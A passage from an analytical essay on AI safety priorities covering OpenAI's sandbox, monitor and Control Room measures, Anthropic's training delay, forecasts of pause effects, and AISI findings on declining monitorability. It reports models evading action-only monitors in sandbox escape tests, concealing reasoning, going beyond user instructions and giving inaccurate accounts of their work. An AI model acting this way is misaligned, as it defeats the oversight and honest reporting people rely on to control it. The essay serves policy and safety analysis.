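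Near the end of that second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

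A safety case might improve *c* for every kind of failure, because the laboratory must explain why its evidence should apply to the real system. But it could also contain slop, and if AI agents write much of the argument and select much of the evidence, a well-organised document could make a bad decision look more careful than it was.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the overall approach as "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. EconoTimes gives the main details:

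- Research models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the sandboxes.
- Monitors track everything that frontier research models do. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt the job. It also stops the output of frontier research models if Control Room itself becomes unavailable.
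- Before employees use a model, staff test whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions.

Most of these measures would work at any value of *w*. The rule for when Control Room becomes unavailable is especially useful, since a capable system that aimed to keep running would otherwise have a reason to disable Control Room. But OpenAI does not say that its sandboxes are impossible to breach, and its models may share blind spots with the research models they are meant to imitate. A stop after 35 seconds would also be too late to prevent some actions, such as sending a short file out of the building.

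Outside reviewers can help with blind spots that a company's staff share. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The rules for these assessments cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors' independence will depend partly on what they can publish when OpenAI disagrees with them.

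OpenAI acknowledges that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases. In September it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not meet its standards.

### Anthropic's delay

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. He explained that the company had decided it needed a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

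The delay is meant to improve security and alignment, which address different failures. Better security for the weights makes it harder for a saboteur to steal a model and make it malicious. Better alignment should mainly reduce indifference, and perhaps also malice that training can produce by accident. According to a reply to StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which might matter more than the six weeks.

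The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislating a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend.

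In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve. The median estimates from the group's model are as follows.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
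| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |

The figures for waiting periods assume that the rule stays in force throughout the acceleration. All are uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is a slight underestimate. The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period interrupts the feedback itself, because it keeps every new AI model from immediately speeding up work on the next.

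Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, since the delay may shrink Anthropic's lead considerably and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The delay was meant to improve Anthropic's alignment and security, and neither figure measures how much better those will be in January.

### Monitors that see less

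Monitoring seems a good candidate to fund first because it can help with all three failures. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a good monitor should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. A mistake usually points to incompetence, while the other two could come from any of the three failures. The monitor can stop the action without first identifying the cause.

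Developers often use one language model to monitor another by reading its actions, its chain of thought or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The institute had predicted such a decline in May, in *Loss of Oversight*, and has since tracked these properties in the models it tests before release.

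According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When AISI told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they were more likely than earlier models to evade a monitor that had access only to their actions. AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

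These results concern what models can hide, and the models in the sandbox test were following instructions, so the results are not evidence that models already hide malicious plans in ordinary use. But AISI does point to recent incidents in which systems did not behave as intended, including one during its own testing.

In the first example, suppose that weaker monitoring doubled the share of failures that people miss. The expected losses would double to 0.06 for incompetence, 20 for indifference and 8 for malice. The ranking would stay the same, but restoring the monitors would prevent a loss of about 14, compared with 8 for eliminating malice. In practice, the share missed would probably not grow equally for all three failures. People can spot an incompetent agent's visible mistakes without reading its chain of thought, so weaker monitoring should matter most for systems that conceal what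 they are doing.

### What the main camps would do first

People disagree about priorities mostly because they differ on how likely each failure is, how easy it would be to detect and how much would be lost. Some of the disagreement is about how much time safety work needs.

| View | What comes first | What the priority assumes |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Not building superintelligence with present methods | Indifferent failure is very likely and people would not survive it |
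| Lifland | A pause in AI research and development | Safety needs many more years |
| Amodei | Careful training, outside checks and a slower pace | Good choices can make the risks very small |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse and misalignment | Ordinary testing prevents most severe mistakes |
| Bowkis and colleagues | Reliable checks on automated safety research | Hidden mistakes can spoil the evidence of safety |
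| Hägele and colleagues | Relatively more work on reward hacking | Future failures will often be inconsistent |
| Yampolskiy | Preventing malevolent design | Someone will build dangerous AI on purpose |
| Macé and colleagues | Cheap measures against spite | Malice could lead to unusually bad outcomes |

These positions are less opposed than they might look in the table. Macé and colleagues, for instance, can recommend inexpensive changes to training without believing that malice is likely. Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes in assessing systems that might be scheming, so their work also protects against malice and indifference.

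Amodei and Lifland disagree. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

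Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try to agree on an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China's leaders were determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping them, and calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous".

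Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If making the next stage safe takes six months, the United States might be able to slow down that much alone. But if it takes five years, no American company or law can delay development that long without giving up the lead, and an agreement with China becomes the first priority. Amodei supports coordination with China, but Lifland thinks the November essay relies on it too little.

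The evidence in earlier sections favours Lifland's doubts about the timetable more than Amodei's confidence. Models still describe their work as better than it is, researchers have trouble telling what a model's goals are, and AISI finds that models are becoming harder to monitor. But none of this shows that a pause would succeed, or that China would respond to one as Lifland hopes. Those are questions about governments, and studying malice, indifference and incompetence in machines does little to answer them.

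They also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei favours blocking a model that reaches certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match, while Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. With a cap, nobody has to decide whether a particular system is safe. That decision could be wrong if there is slop in the safety evidence or the system behaves well only in tests, but neither problem would change how many processors a company may use. But a cap also slows research on harmless systems.

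Lifland supports Amodei's nearer-term proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Both also favour waiting periods, though Lifland wants longer ones. A government that cannot decide between their forecasts could begin with these measures.

### One system, several failures

A critic might say that the three failures should not guide priorities at all, because a single system can fail in all three ways.

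OpenAI did not have to settle what caused GPT-6.1 Astra's failures in testing before deciding not to release it. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done. Going beyond the instructions was incompetence if the model misjudged what the user would allow, and indifference if it knew the user would object and carried on. The inaccurate account might be careless work or an attempt at concealment.

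The failures can also have a common cause. Training that rewards the appearance of success may produce slop, cheating and, if Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment is a guide, behaviour that looks hostile. Suppose that broken training tasks account for half of the expected loss from indifference in the first table and a quarter of that from malice. Removing them would prevent a loss of 6 (5 from indifference and 1 from malice), whereas eliminating malice would prevent a loss of only 4. A laboratory that funded a separate programme for each failure might not assign this work to any of them.

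One failure can also lead to another. If an incompetent system builds an indifferent successor, the successor's indifference does the damage, but people should have prevented the incompetence that led to it.

These are good arguments for organising safety work by remedy, as Shah and colleagues do, rather than giving each failure its own budget, and for starting with remedies that work whatever the cause of the failure.

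But the critic goes too far in dismissing the distinction, because a remedy for one failure can make another worse. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps a system that would otherwise give up too early, but it leads a system that cares too little about other people's property to try more ways of bypassing security.

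A laboratory that counts all failures together could miss a rise in harm. Suppose an old model abandons 98 tasks a month and commits two break-ins, while its more persistent successor abandons 54 tasks and commits six break-ins. Total failures fall from 100 to 60. But if an abandoned task does 1 unit of harm and a break-in does 100, monthly harm rises from 298 units to 654.
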